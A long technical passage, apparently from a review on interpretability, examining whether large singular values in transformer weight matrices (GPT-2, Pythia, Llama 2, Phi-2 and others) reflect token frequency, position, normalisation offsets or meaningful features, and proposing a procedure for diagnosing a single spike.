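Some neurons in the last layer also adjust how far the output leans towards common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues looked for them in Pythia 410M, whose training text is public. They defined the frequency direction over the vocabulary as the centred log-frequency,

$$f_t=\log q_t-\frac1V\sum_{s}\log q_s$$

where $q_t$ is the share of token $t$ in the training text. Subtracting the average removes the constant offset, so $f$ contains only differences between tokens. They fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in loss. Then they repeated the measurement while holding the component of the scores along $f$ at its original value. For a handful of neurons, much of the effect on the loss disappeared, which means that those neurons work mainly by moving the scores along $f$. Stolfo and colleagues also found such neurons in GPT-2 small and Pythia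 1B.

One frequency neuron, neuron 417 of layer 23, lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones, yet when it is active, the model's output moves closer to the overall token frequency distribution. This is possible only if the model otherwise gives common tokens more probability than their frequency warrants, as Stolfo and colleagues conclude. Macocco and colleagues report a similar-sounding result, that Pythia 12B predicts common words more often than they occur, but they count only the model's top choice in each context. A perfectly calibrated model would do that too, since "the" can be the likeliest next word in many places where it doesn't come next. Nobody has yet checked whether the frequency neurons write into the outlier dimensions, though their output weights would show this directly.

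### Centring and weighting the rows

Subtracting $\mu$ from every row leaves predictions unchanged because it shifts all scores equally, but it can change the spectrum a great deal. Centring lowers the top singular value to somewhere between the old $s_1$ and $s_2$, which for Qwen are 135.43 and 22.88. If $\|\mu\|$ is at its ceiling of 0.35, the top singular component disappears entirely and the new top value is 22.88. Miyashita attributes Qwen's ratio of 5.9 between the first two singular values to broad and less curated training data, but the ratio might then come mostly from an offset that has no effect on the output.

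Offsets can also distort a measure of frequency. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) built an "average token" vector from the logarithms of corpus frequencies. They removed one singular direction of the unembedding matrix at a time and measured the relative change in the scores of the 100 most common tokens. The scores changed most when the removed direction was at either end of the spectrum, and more at the end with the smallest singular values. Wu, Cui and colleagues conclude that both ends encode frequent tokens.

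However, they did not centre the log-frequencies. If the $r$-th most common of 150,000 tokens has a probability proportional to $1/r$, the average log-probability is about −13.4 over the whole vocabulary and −6.2 over the top 100 tokens. Removing a pure offset would then shift every score by 13.4, which is 2.2 times the average size of the common tokens' scores and about equal to that of random tokens. Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast between common and random tokens in Qwen and took it as evidence that frequency is encoded. At least part of the peak at the top end could therefore be an offset.

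Their text-similarity experiments avoid this problem because they compare hidden vectors with each other and don't use softmax. Removing half of the 896 singular directions from the text vectors of Qwen2.5-0.5B changed the average score on 49 benchmark datasets as follows.

| Directions removed | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.07 |
| Both ends of the spectrum | 54.57 |
| Smallest singular values | 53.19 |
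| Largest singular values | 47.53 |
| Middle of the spectrum | 47.13 |

Removing the half of the directions with the largest singular values makes the vectors less useful for telling texts apart, so those directions together contain useful content. The test doesn't isolate the top one or two directions, where an offset would be.

Centring still counts each vocabulary item once, however rare it is. In the $1/r$ example, the 100,000 rarest tokens are two thirds of the rows but only 9% of the text, and the 100 most common are 0.07% of the rows and 41% of the text. For predictions, what matters is how far a small change $\epsilon$ in $h$ moves the probabilities. To second order, the divergence between the old and new distributions is

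$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\tfrac12\sum_t p_t\,\big((w_t-\mu_p)\cdot\epsilon\big)^2,\qquad \mu_p=\sum_t p_t w_t$$

The matching spectrum is therefore that of the rows $\sqrt{p_t}\,(w_t-\mu_p)$, with token frequencies for $p_t$ as a reasonable average.

Weighting rows by token frequency would change the interpretation of Gemma's long-s vectors if long-s tokens are rare. About 3,800 rows that share a component of length 1 produce a singular value of 61.4, the size of Gemma's fifth. If those tokens make up one in 100,000 tokens of text, their combined strength in the weighted matrix is about 0.003, compared with 0.2 for a single token that has a component of the same length and makes up 4% of the text. Weighting has its own bias, since the leading directions would then mostly describe differences among commas, articles and prepositions. Topic words are individually rare, so a direction that separates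 medicine from law could rank low in the weighted spectrum and still matter on the pages where those words occur.

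## Directions for position, normalisation and constant offsets

Token frequency explains some of the largest singular values in the embedding and unembedding matrices. Position, normalisation and constant offsets could explain others elsewhere in the model, and each would affect the weights differently.

### Position vectors

GPT-2 stores position in a matrix with 1,024 rows, one for each place in the text, and adds the matching row to each token's embedding. According to *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, the rows trace out a helix, which needs only three directions. A matrix like this must have very large singular values. If every row had length 1 and three directions shared the energy (the sum of squared entries) equally, each of the three singular values would be $\sqrt{1024/3} = 18.5$. The largest singular value of a 1,024 × 768 matrix of random noise with the same energy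 would be about 2.2.

These spikes encode position, since the rows of the matrix correspond to positions. It is less clear whether they lead to spikes in other matrices. A query or key matrix that uses position has to read those three directions, so one could measure what fraction of the squared length of its leading reading direction lies in their span. For a random direction, the fraction would be about 0.4%.

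Gibson (2025) found that in three GPT-2 models the position vectors have similar lengths after about the first hundred positions. He suggests that this helps the model handle LayerNorm. If the length of the position vectors varied along the text, LayerNorm's divisor would change, and so would the scale of everything else in the residual stream.

In GPT-2 small, the position vectors vary mostly within one cluster of coordinates, and the token embeddings have averages far from zero in many of the same coordinates. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) found that coordinate 557 had the smallest value in 96.6% of BERT-base's token vectors, and that coordinate 588 had the largest value in all of RoBERTa-base's. Kovaleva and colleagues found BERT's outliers at coordinates 308 and 381 instead, probably because they used a different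 copy of the model.

Luo and colleagues traced the outliers to the position embedding matrix. In BERT, coordinate 557 is extreme only in the row for the first position. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 is the largest entry in 99.8% of the rows from the fourth onwards. The LayerNorm gains or biases at these coordinates are also among the largest in most layers, which would keep the outliers large after each normalisation.

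Coordinate 588 of RoBERTa's position matrix is large in nearly every row, so it does not distinguish one position from another. It looks more like a constant offset that happens to be stored there. With about 500 rows, a shared value of $a$ in one coordinate makes the largest singular value at least about $22a$, and the corresponding singular vector would lie almost exactly along an outlier dimension.

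Luo and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict each token's position from its vector, and the outlier coordinates contributed most to its predictions in every layer. However, they measured a coordinate's contribution as its value times the classifier's weight, and the classifier had no bias term. Early positions are more common than late ones because sentences vary in length, and a classifier without a bias needs a constant input to account for this. An outlier dimension would provide one. In higher layers, the classifier became less accurate while the outliers still contributed the most, which also fits a constant offset better than a position signal.

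Their most direct test was to train RoBERTa-base from scratch with and without position embeddings. The model with them developed an outlier at coordinate 81, and the model without them had no outliers. But the model without them barely learned to predict words, reaching a perplexity of 354.0 compared with 4.3 for the other. In Kovaleva and colleagues' BERT run, the outlier began to form at about the time the loss began to fall, so the model without position embeddings may not have learned enough to develop one.

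### Position in rotary models

Models with rotary position embedding have no position matrix and add no position vector to the stream. Llama 2 7B, one such model, still has 10 outlier dimensions, so outliers can occur without position vectors. The clearest position effect in these models is that they treat the first token differently. Gibson notes that models without position vectors might still build up position information in the stream, and that the same reasons for keeping the stream's length stable would apply.

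Rotary embedding may also move the directions related to position from one side of a weight matrix to the other. In Llama 2 7B, each head's 128 query and key coordinates form 64 pairs. The fastest pair rotates by 1 radian per token, and the slowest by about 0.0001, which is less than half a radian over 4,096 tokens. A head that always attends to the previous token, whatever it is, needs queries and keys that are nearly the same for every token and lie partly in the fast pairs, so that the score changes sharply with distance. The query and key matrices must therefore read something that all tokens share.

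In a rotary model, a spike that encodes position should read a constant component of the stream through its input direction $v_1$. Only its output direction $u_1$ would show that it concerns position, so someone who looked only at $v_1$ would call it an offset. Measuring how much of $u_1$ lies in each rotary pair would separate heads that attend by distance, which need the fast-rotating pairs, from heads with a sink, which need the slow ones.

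### Learned gains and the choice of matrix

LayerNorm and RMSNorm multiply each coordinate by a learned gain just before a weight matrix reads it. Take a matrix with no preferred direction and gains of 4 and 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\4&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix has two singular values of 1.41. The product has singular values of 5.66 and 1.41, and the input direction for the larger one lies entirely along the first coordinate. A model could store the first matrix with gains of 4 and 1, or the product with gains of 1 and 1, and its output would be the same for every input, although only the product has the larger singular value and the larger entries for the first coordinate.

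A third version, for LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean. The table gives the largest singular value of a 4,096 × 4,096 noise matrix with standard deviation 1, whose random edge is 128. Any gain not mentioned is 1.

| Structure | Weights alone | With gains | With gains and centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gain of 3 | 128 | 204 | 204 |
| One column with s.d. 3 and a gain of 1/3 | 204 | 128 | 128 |
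| Offset of 0.05 on every weight | 225 | 225 | 128 |

The last column is the right one for studying what a model with LayerNorm computes, and the middle column is the right one for a model with RMSNorm. The first column is the right one for studying how training shaped the stored weights. Published counts of spikes usually come from the stored weights.

Some comparisons don't depend on this choice. The query, key and value matrices of a block share one set of gains, so the gains can't explain why coordinate 2533 in Llama 2 has a band in every query matrix but in only one value matrix. Including the near-zero gains in the GPT-2 medium block that Conjecture plotted would shorten a few columns, which is more likely to remove spikes than to create them.

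Normalisation also makes it hard to compare singular values across layers. Conjecture found that in GPT-2 small and medium, the matrices that write to the residual stream have larger norms in later layers, while the norms of those that read from it stay roughly constant. A likely reason is that the residual-stream vectors get longer. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) reports that in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, their average length rises from 25.9 at layer 2 to 131.9 at layer 28. Normalisation divides out this growth before each block, so a late block must write a vector about five times as long as an early one to have the same effect. Dividing each singular value by its own matrix's random edge removes this difference in scale.

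Outlier dimensions may also exist partly to control the divisor. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that models use outliers to rescale the other coordinates through normalisation, and cites earlier work that found outliers with the same function in StyleGAN, an image generator. If a coordinate only has to make the divisor larger, blocks should write to it strongly but read little from it. In Dewage and colleagues' band counts, coordinates 1512 in Llama 2 and 4055 in Llama 3 fit this description, since their bands lie mostly or entirely in the output matrices. One could test this by including the coordinate when computing the divisor, then setting it to zero before the next matrix reads it. If the coordinate only sets the scale, the model's predictions should hardly change.

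### The average activation

Most of the extreme activations in a trained model can come from one vector that every token shares. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* because extreme values make it hard to train models with 4-bit numbers. They trained a model with the Qwen3-0.6B architecture on 100 billion tokens and split each activation matrix into its average over tokens and a remainder. For the largest 0.1% of entries, they measured how much of each entry's square came from the average. In deep layers, the median share rose from negligible early in training to about 95% late in training.

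The 95% share means that the coordinate is large on most tokens, as in an outlier dimension. Massive activations occur on too few tokens to move the average much, so they would give a share near zero. A feed-forward input in this model has 1,024 coordinates, so the top 0.1% is about one entry per token, and a single outlier dimension could supply nearly all of those entries.

Cao and colleagues also report that the average activation vector in the last layer has a cosine of nearly 0.99 with the activations' top right singular vector. A large average makes this alignment almost automatic, and the same is true of the average row of an unembedding matrix. The growth of the average during training, relative to the typical length of an activation vector, is more informative.

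These are singular values of activations, but a shared average also affects the weights. With $x_t$ for the input at token $t$, $\delta_t$ for the error signal at the output, and bars for averages over $l$ tokens, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=\sum_t(\delta_t-\bar\delta)(x_t-\bar x)^\top + l\,\bar\delta\,\bar x^\top$$

The last term has rank one, and its input direction is that of the average input, $\bar x$. If $\bar\delta$ keeps roughly the same direction over many updates, the term builds up into a spike with this input direction. Cao and colleagues found that error signals have a much weaker average than activations, but a weak average may be enough to produce a spike. Suppose there are 512 texts of 2,048 tokens each, about a million tokens, and $\bar x$ is 0.4 times the typical input length. If the remainders of $x_t$ and $\delta_t$ were unrelated, the last term would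 be as large as the first when $\bar\delta$ was only about 0.25% of the typical error signal.

*Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for $\bar\delta$ to have a steady sign, at least early in training. It proves that in a freshly initialised network with ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), the error signal at every active unit is positive or zero on average. Gradient descent therefore moves the unit's weights in the direction opposite to its average input. In a plain network, the inputs have already passed through ReLU and are never negative, so the weights drift below zero. The drift also occurs in networks trained on random inputs and targets, so it does not depend on structure in the data.

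Shvetsov and colleagues say that normalisation with centring suppresses the drift, but their results support this mainly for BatchNorm, which subtracts each unit's average over many examples. In an image network with BatchNorm, 44% of the inputs to ReLU were negative. In a simpler network, 68.6% were negative with LayerNorm and 68.4% with RMSNorm. LayerNorm centres each vector separately, so it doesn't remove a vector that all tokens share.

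### Feed-forward thresholds in Phi-2

In a transformer, the feed-forward block reads the residual stream, where inputs can have either sign but still share an average. The same push should turn the rows of the up matrix against that average. Tuomi measured this in Phi-2. With $w$ for a hidden unit's row of weights, $b_n$ for its learned bias and $\bar x$ for the average normalised input, the unit's average input to the activation function is exactly

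$$w\cdot\bar x+b_n$$

At layer 10, the median of the first term is −1.226 and the median of the second is −0.022. In the four tabulated layers, the first term is 48 to 56 times the size of the second. Most units are therefore off by default because of a vector in the model's residual stream. The parameter designed to set this default contributes very little. The median unit is active on 7.6% of tokens, compared with 48% in an untrained copy.

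To test whether the direction matters, Tuomi either removed the component of the stream along its average at layer 10 or moved it onto a different direction. The table shows how much the share of strongly active units rose from about 1% in the intact model, and how much the next-token probabilities changed.

| Component along the average | Rise in strongly active units | Divergence of predictions |
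|---|---|---|
| Removed | 8.5 points | 0.516 |
| Moved to a random direction | 7.8 points | 0.484 |
| Moved to layer 18's average direction | 0.3 points | 0.004 |

The second row rules out the explanation that the units only need the stream to have a certain length. Tuomi also produced the effect without editing the model, by giving it one token repeated many times. This raised LayerNorm's divisor by a factor of 8 to 15 and shrank the shared component. At layer 24, the percentage of active units rose from 8.7% to 79.1%.

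Tuomi does not compute singular values, but his figures imply a spike. The shared direction accounts for roughly 0.5% to 1.4% of the squared length of a typical row. In Phi-2's 10,240 × 2,560 up matrix, a singular value at the random edge would account for 0.09% of the total squared length. If typical rows are representative of the matrix, it stretches the shared direction by 2.4 to 4 times the edge value, and its largest singular value is at least that large. The shared direction is hard to see in any single row, because about 99% of the row's squared length lies in other directions. The spike would serve as a threshold and respond about equally to almost every text. Its direction depends somewhat on the kind of text, since the average for code has a cosine of 0.76 to 0.84 with the average for prose.

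In a wider scan of eight models, the six from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, TinyLlama and SmolLM families show the same arrangement. The two OPT models don't, because their LayerNorm biases almost exactly cancel the shared component. OPT also depends little on its few outlier dimensions, so it may rely more than other models on explicit parameters for its constants. Some of the causal tests, including the one in the table, cover only Phi-2.

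In Pythia 410M, the coupling grows quickly between updates 512 and 4,000, peaks at about 8,000 and then partly weakens. *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) reports that the average hidden state also overshoots during training in this model, in OLMo 2 1B and in Amber 7B. The two may be the same event, since weights that counteract an average should grow and shrink with it.

The shared direction in Phi-2 is mostly separate from the outlier dimensions. The 20 largest outlier coordinates of the last layer hold 10% to 23% of the direction's squared length, compared with 0.8% for a random direction. Only two to five of the shared direction's 20 largest coordinates are among those outliers. Its cosine with the directions of the attention sink and the massive activations is at most 0.27. The reading direction of the up-matrix spike should therefore be spread over many coordinates.

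Tuomi reports that in other models, where massive activations are strong, the average concentrates on the same coordinates as those activations, and the extreme entries that Cao and colleagues report come from the average itself. A spike that reads the average would then also read the outlier coordinates. So the spike of a given matrix, which looks unrelated to those coordinates in Phi-2, could look almost identical to them in Qwen3.

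## Arguments that the spikes carry meaning

There are two arguments that the spikes carry meaning, although most spikes whose cause is known so far look mechanical. First, some singular vectors yield lists of related words when projected onto the vocabulary. Second, in ablation experiments, a model can no longer answer questions once its large singular values are removed.

### Readable singular vectors

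The first argument has three premises.

1. A weight matrix acts most strongly along the singular vectors with the largest singular values.
2. Most of these vectors, projected onto the vocabulary, give groups of tokens with a common subject.
3. A random matrix gives no such groups, so training must have produced them.

If all three premises hold, the largest singular values encode subjects. The first premise is safe to assume only when inputs have components of similar size in every direction, which massive activations and outlier dimensions prevent.

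Researchers at Conjecture gathered evidence for the other two premises in 2022, mostly in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. For each head, they multiplied the value and output matrices, which gives the map from what the head reads at a token to what it adds to the residual stream. They decomposed this product, computed the dot product of each residual-stream singular vector with every row of the unembedding matrix, and listed the top tokens. They did the same for the feed-forward input and output matrices. Miyashita's method for the unembedding matrix is similar but does not need these dot products.

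In one attention head of layer 22, separate singular vectors correspond to words for writing, recordings, journals and social media. Conjecture judged about 70% to 80% of the top 50 vectors in the later layers readable. Its researchers also labelled 960 feed-forward directions by hand, accepting a direction when roughly three quarters of its tokens fitted one subject. Few directions in the first five layers passed, and the share rose with depth. Random Gaussian matrices gave no coherent lists of tokens.

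Deletion experiments also give good causal evidence that some singular vectors have the effects their word lists suggest, although a single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. Another head in layer 22 has one vector for fire and one for ice. Deleting the fire vector lowered the probability of "fire" in a suitable sentence much more than deleting other vectors did, and deleting the ice vector raised that probability.

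However, the second premise fails for the vector with the largest singular value. Conjecture found that the tokens at its two ends are almost always the most common and the least common ones. In the hand-labelled data, readability is low for this vector, highest in the middle of the range, and lower again further down.

Conjecture also had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of the feed-forward matrices in three sizes of GPT-2. GPT-3 labeled 70% to 80% of them as readable at every rank, including the top ones. Conjecture calls this a major inconsistency. The prompt may explain it, because one of its worked examples treats a list of frequent tokens (commas, "the", "and", "a" and similar) as sharing a concept, with the sample answer that most of them are prepositions.

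The random-matrix comparison is also weak support for the third premise. It shows that training shaped the matrix, but not that the singular vectors are special directions within it. If a head handles only literature, projecting almost any direction it can write to onto the vocabulary will give a list of literary words. A stricter control would rotate the singular vectors at random among themselves and project the results.

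Readers of the work raised the related problem that a little noise mixes the singular vectors of two nearly equal singular values. For example, if a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix has entries 10 and 9.9, adding 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries turns its singular vectors by 32 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 20 and 10, the same noise turns them by only 0.6 degrees. The vector of an isolated spike is therefore well defined, while a readable vector from a crowded part of the spectrum could be one of many possible mixtures.

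The argument has two further gaps. The projection worked much less well on the product of the query and key matrices, where Conjecture suggests the processing is syntactic. Yet the spectra of the query matrices depart most from randomness. Conjecture also didn't compare the singular values with a random edge, so we don't know how many of the readable vectors belong to spikes.

### Whether meaning sits below the largest spike

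In a comment on Conjecture's work, Davis Brown reported that in image networks the top singular direction is systematically less interpretable than the rest. In VGG-16, an image classifier, it tended to encode something like a fur or hair texture, which is common to many classes. This direction resembles the frequency vectors in GPT-2, since both correspond to a property that many outputs share.

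A small example shows why this might happen. Each row of a matrix is a token, each column is a type of context, and a 1 means that the token can occur in that context.

| Token | Animal text | Legal text |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 0 |
| judge | 0 | 1 |
| court | 0 | 1 |
| the | 1 | 1 |

The singular values are 2 and 1.41. The direction with the larger value weights both columns equally, and its entries are 0.71 for "the" and 0.35 for every other word, so it orders the words by how common they are. The other direction separates the words by topic, with one sign for "cat" and "dog", the opposite sign for "judge" and "court", and zero for "the". If we subtract each column's average first, the topic direction keeps its singular value of 1.41 and the frequency direction's falls to 0.63.

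*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) develops this idea for a full vocabulary. It argues that next-token training leads a model to use the singular vectors of a centred token-context matrix, where each vector represents a concept and the sign of a token's entry shows whether the token is associated with that concept or opposed to it. This is a theory of the learning process rather than a measurement of large models. If it is right, a weight matrix that still contains the shared offset could have its most meaningful directions just after the top one.

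Real attention heads fit this only in part. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, decomposed the query-key product of each head in GPT-2 small, with the biases folded into the matrix. They studied sentences such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", where the right continuation is "Jerry". Head 6 of layer 9 helps to find the name. Its singular directions include these:

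| Rank among 64 directions | What it responds to | Measured values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first token of the text | 20 to 25 times larger than on later tokens |
| 7 | Names as against actions | +3.52 on names, −4.44 on action words |
| 28 | Names, especially at first mention | 5.22 on the first "Kevin", 2.07 on the second |

The top direction marks position, and the same pattern appears in other heads. The folded-in query bias probably contributes, because Ran-Milo and colleagues found that it causes much of GPT-2's attention sink. The name-related directions are well down the list, not just below the largest spike. They are also only loosely semantic, since the prompts follow templates and a direction that separates names from verbs could reflect grammar.

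Ahmad and colleagues then learned which directions the model needs for a task. For the name task they kept about 9% of the directions, and the reduced model matched the full model's prediction 77% of the time. For choosing a pronoun, a model with 3% of the directions matched 86% of the time, but for comparing years, one with 5% matched only 33% of the time. The chosen directions reproduced the model's behaviour much better than the directions with the largest singular values did.

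*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* found that in Pythia 160M, one to four singular directions typically account for a head's attention to a token in the name task. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values, the kind of control that Conjecture's experiment lacked, removed this concentration. This supports the claim that singular vectors are meaningful directions. However, the largest contributions often come from the smallest singular values, which counts against the claim that the directions with the largest singular values are the most meaningful.

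The same paper gives a theory of what a head's top singular vector should be. Suppose the head should attend whenever feature $x_1$ is present in the query token and feature $y_1$ in the key token. After training, the query-key product has one nonzero singular value, and its query-side vector is

$$u_1 \propto \Sigma_X^{-1}x_1,\qquad \Sigma_X=XX^\top$$

where the columns of $X$ are all the features that can occur in the query token. If these features point equally in all directions, $u_1$ lies exactly along $x_1$. Nothing in the theory requires $x_1$ to be a topic. "This is the first token" is also a feature, and in GPT-2's head it seems to be the one with the largest singular value.

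The inverse matrix matters when an outlier dimension is present. If $\Sigma_X$ is 100 along one coordinate and 1 along another, and $x_1$ is (1, 1), then $u_1$ is proportional to (0.01, 1), which almost ignores the outlier coordinate. So a head that attends by meaning should avoid reading outlier dimensions, and a spike that lies along one probably has a different function. The paper warns that some singular vectors in real models may instead align with "cone directions", which many features share.

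The top singular directions sometimes carry meaning. *Traveling Words* (2023) lists three tokens for each end of each singular direction in individual attention heads. In head 4 of layer 11, the top direction has "them, their, him" at one end, but the other end has strings such as "cloneembedreportprint", which almost never occur in ordinary text. Some later directions have spelled-out numbers or single capital letters at one end and word fragments with no visible theme at the other.

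### Damage from removing the large singular values

The ablation argument starts from the premise that singular values above the random edge hold what the model learned, while those below it are mostly noise. Removing the values above the edge reduces a model to guessing, and removing the same number from below it does much less harm. The large singular values must therefore hold most of the model's knowledge.

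Dewage and colleagues tested this on MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible ending to a passage, and in PIQA it answers questions about everyday physical tasks. Guessing scores about 0.25 on MMLU and HellaSwag and 0.5 on PIQA. The table includes the estimated share of each matrix's energy that each cut removed.

| Model | Singular values zeroed | Number | Energy removed | HellaSwag | MMLU |
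|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Above the threshold, all four attention matrices | 112,458 | 44–88% | 0.814 → 0.256 | 0.627 → 0.269 |
| Llama 1 7B | Below, all four | 139,423 | 5–8% | 0.761 → 0.754 | 0.352 → 0.292 |
| Llama 2 7B | Below, all four | 139,754 | 5–8% | 0.760 → 0.737 | 0.458 → 0.358 |
| Llama 2 7B | Below, all four | 186,273 | 7–11% | 0.760 → 0.710 | 0.458 → 0.329 |
| Llama 3 8B | Below, output only | 47,676 | 8% | 0.821 → 0.789 | 0.660 → 0.606 |
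| Llama 3 8B | Below, value only | 7,013 | 15% | 0.821 → 0.649 | 0.660 → 0.254 |

Mistral's PIQA score fell from 0.823 to 0.508. The energy estimates for the cuts below the threshold assume that the randomly chosen values had average energy for their group. In Llama 2's query matrices, for example, the 2,577 values below the threshold hold 12.2% of the energy. The largest cut removed 1,519 of them, so it removed about 7% of the energy.

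The two kinds of cut remove the same number of singular values but different amounts of energy. Dewage and colleagues' threshold is so low that removing the values above it would take out 72% of the energy of a square matrix of pure noise. Any cut that large should be expected to break a model. They also ran the two kinds of cut on different models. They did not remove the values below the threshold in Mistral, or the values above it in any Llama model.

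Only 12.5% of the energy in Mistral's query matrices lies below the threshold, so a cut there could not remove as much energy as the Mistral cut did. It would be easier to shrink the cut to the largest singular values, zeroing just enough of them to remove 7% of the energy, and compare this with a 7% cut from below in the same model. Repeating the random cuts would also help, as Dewage and colleagues acknowledge.

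Even cuts that remove little energy do more harm than the ablation argument allows. In Llama 2, the largest cut of the smallest singular values removed at most about 11% of each matrix's energy, but it lowered the MMLU score above guessing by 62% and the HellaSwag equivalent by only 10%. In Llama 3, zeroing 7,013 small singular values in the value matrices alone reduced MMLU to the level of guessing. By the logic of the ablation argument, this would show that the small singular values of the value matrices hold the model's knowledge.

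Dewage and colleagues take the Llama 3 result to mean that learned structure in the value matrices is spread over many singular values. That may be right, but the benchmark's format could also explain the result. MMLU is usually scored by which answer letter the model gives the highest probability, whereas HellaSwag and PIQA compare the probabilities of whole answers. A cut that made Llama 3 favour one letter on every question would bring MMLU to chance without erasing any facts. This explanation fits the small drop in PIQA after the same cut, only 3 points, and the MMLU scores, which were between 0.246 and 0.265 for all four groups of subjects.

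The more basic problem is that removing mechanical structure can also destroy a model. In Llama 2 7B, setting four massive activations to zero made the perplexity infinite, but replacing them with their averages changed almost nothing. Zeroing a matrix component therefore can't show whether it stores knowledge or supplies a constant that the rest of the model depends on. The Mistral cut removed sinks, offsets and any semantic content together, so almost any mixture of them could explain its result.

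### A procedure for diagnosing one spike

Replacing a component with its average separates these cases much better. This and the other checks together give a procedure for a single spike with singular value $s$, reading direction $v$ and writing direction $u$.

1. Check that $s$ exceeds the correct random edge, with the learned gains folded into the matrix if it reads the residual stream.

2. Measure how concentrated the residual-stream vector is. This is $v$ for a matrix that reads the stream and $u$ for one that writes to it. The quantity $1/\sum_i v_i^4$, or the same with $u$, estimates how many coordinates matter. It is 1 for a single coordinate and about a third of the width for a random direction, or 1,365 in a model of width 4,096.

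3. Shuffle the entries of the matrix. A spike that survives comes from very large weights or a shared offset. Subtracting the matrix's average and shuffling again shows which.

4. Compare the residual-stream vector with the average activation, the frequency direction, the average first-token vector and the axes of the massive channels. Use the squared cosine, which gives the share of the vector that each direction explains. The share expected by chance is about 0.02% in 4,096 dimensions.

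5. Run the model on ordinary text and record the coefficient $a_t=v\cdot x_t$ for each token $t$. Then replace it with an average and measure the loss.

6. Read whatever variation remains, by listing the passages where it is largest and projecting the vector onto the vocabulary. Compare the list with those from random rotations of nearby singular vectors.

The fifth step needs more than one average. If $g(t)$ is the token's group (first token, delimiter or other), its coefficient splits into

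$$a_t=\bar a+\big(\bar a_{g(t)}-\bar a\big)+r_t$$

Replacing $a_t$ with the overall average $\bar a$ keeps only a constant offset. If the loss barely changes, the spike is an offset. Replacing $a_t$ with the group average $\bar a_{g(t)}$ also preserves the differences between first tokens, delimiters and other tokens. If the loss recovers only with the group averages, the spike marks positions or token types. If the loss stays high even with them, the remainder $r_t$ matters, and there is a reason to look for semantic content only in that case.

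For example, suppose the coefficient is 50 on the first of 512 tokens and averages 1 on the others, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first token accounts for 95% of the variance, but all the content could be in the other 5%, so variance alone can't show where the content is.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) used a similar design for massive activations in a wider range of models, including GPT-2, Falcon, OPT and Phi-2. It computed separate averages for starting tokens and other tokens on 100 samples from one text collection, then inserted these averages while the model processed text from three other collections. Using different text for the averages tests whether the values are constant across texts.

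### The step-up block of Llama 2 7B

Published numbers are enough to carry out most of this procedure for one case, the feed-forward block in layer 2 of Llama 2 7B. Wang and colleagues fitted a linear map to the whole block and found its leading singular direction. Because the map combines three weight matrices, this direction is a stand-in for a spike in a single matrix. They don't compare its singular value with the largest expected from a random matrix, but it was the only input direction that produced an output with a very large norm.

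The layer's leading writing direction is concentrated in two of 4,096 coordinates, 1415 and 2533. It is about 6 degrees from the average vector of the large-norm tokens, which have nearly all their length in those coordinates. In the hidden state that Sun, Chen and colleagues tabulate, the two largest values are 2,622 and 1,547. If both belong to one token, the next two, 802 and 477, belong to another, because massive activations occur only in these two coordinates. The two largest values then hold at least 96% of their token's squared length, even if all the smaller values in the table belong to it too. Allowing for the 6 degrees, the two coordinates hold roughly 90% or more of the writing direction's squared length, and the effective number of coordinates is about 1.6.

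Shuffling would need the stored matrices, and neither group reports doing it. For the comparison step, the writing direction clearly matches the massive channels, and the reading direction responds to position. The reading direction accounts for about 18% of a token's squared length when the token comes first, and much less when the same token comes second. Neither group compared the reading direction with the frequency direction or the average activation.

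Replacing the massive activations with their averages didn't change perplexity on WikiText, and raised it only from 7.85 to 7.86 on C4 (web text) and from 8.57 to 8.59 on PG-19 (books). The values in the two channels both vary by about 5.5% of their averages, as they would if a single coefficient controlled them. Fixing that coefficient on these tokens therefore barely changes perplexity, and the variation this removes has no visible content. By this test, the direction is mechanical, marking first tokens and some delimiters with a nearly fixed vector.

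The diagnosis is incomplete for the other tokens, because Sun, Chen and colleagues left their values unchanged. An ordinary token should receive only about 1 in the larger channel, compared with an average length of about 47 after this layer. This small contribution may still matter, because Yu and colleagues infer that super weights also act through ordinary tokens. Replacing the coefficient with its average on ordinary tokens alone would show whether that effect is also constant or varies with the text.

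## Models trained without attention sinks

The step-up block of Llama 2 7B writes a nearly fixed vector onto the first token, and later attention heads use that token as a sink. If some spikes exist to support sinks, a model that never develops sinks should lack those spikes but still have the ones that encode token frequency. Several changes to the architecture remove sinks, massive activations or both, and most do little or no harm to the quality of the model's predictions.

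### Other ways for a head to add nothing

A sink with a short value vector lets a head add almost nothing. Gated attention offers a more direct way. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output $y$ by a gate computed from the current token's normalised residual-stream vector $x$:

$$y' = y\odot\mathrm{sigmoid}(W_g x)$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When the gate is near 0, the head adds almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

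The many versions tested were all mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them used for any one token, and each was trained on 400 billion tokens. The activation column gives the largest value in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
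| One for each output number of each head | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
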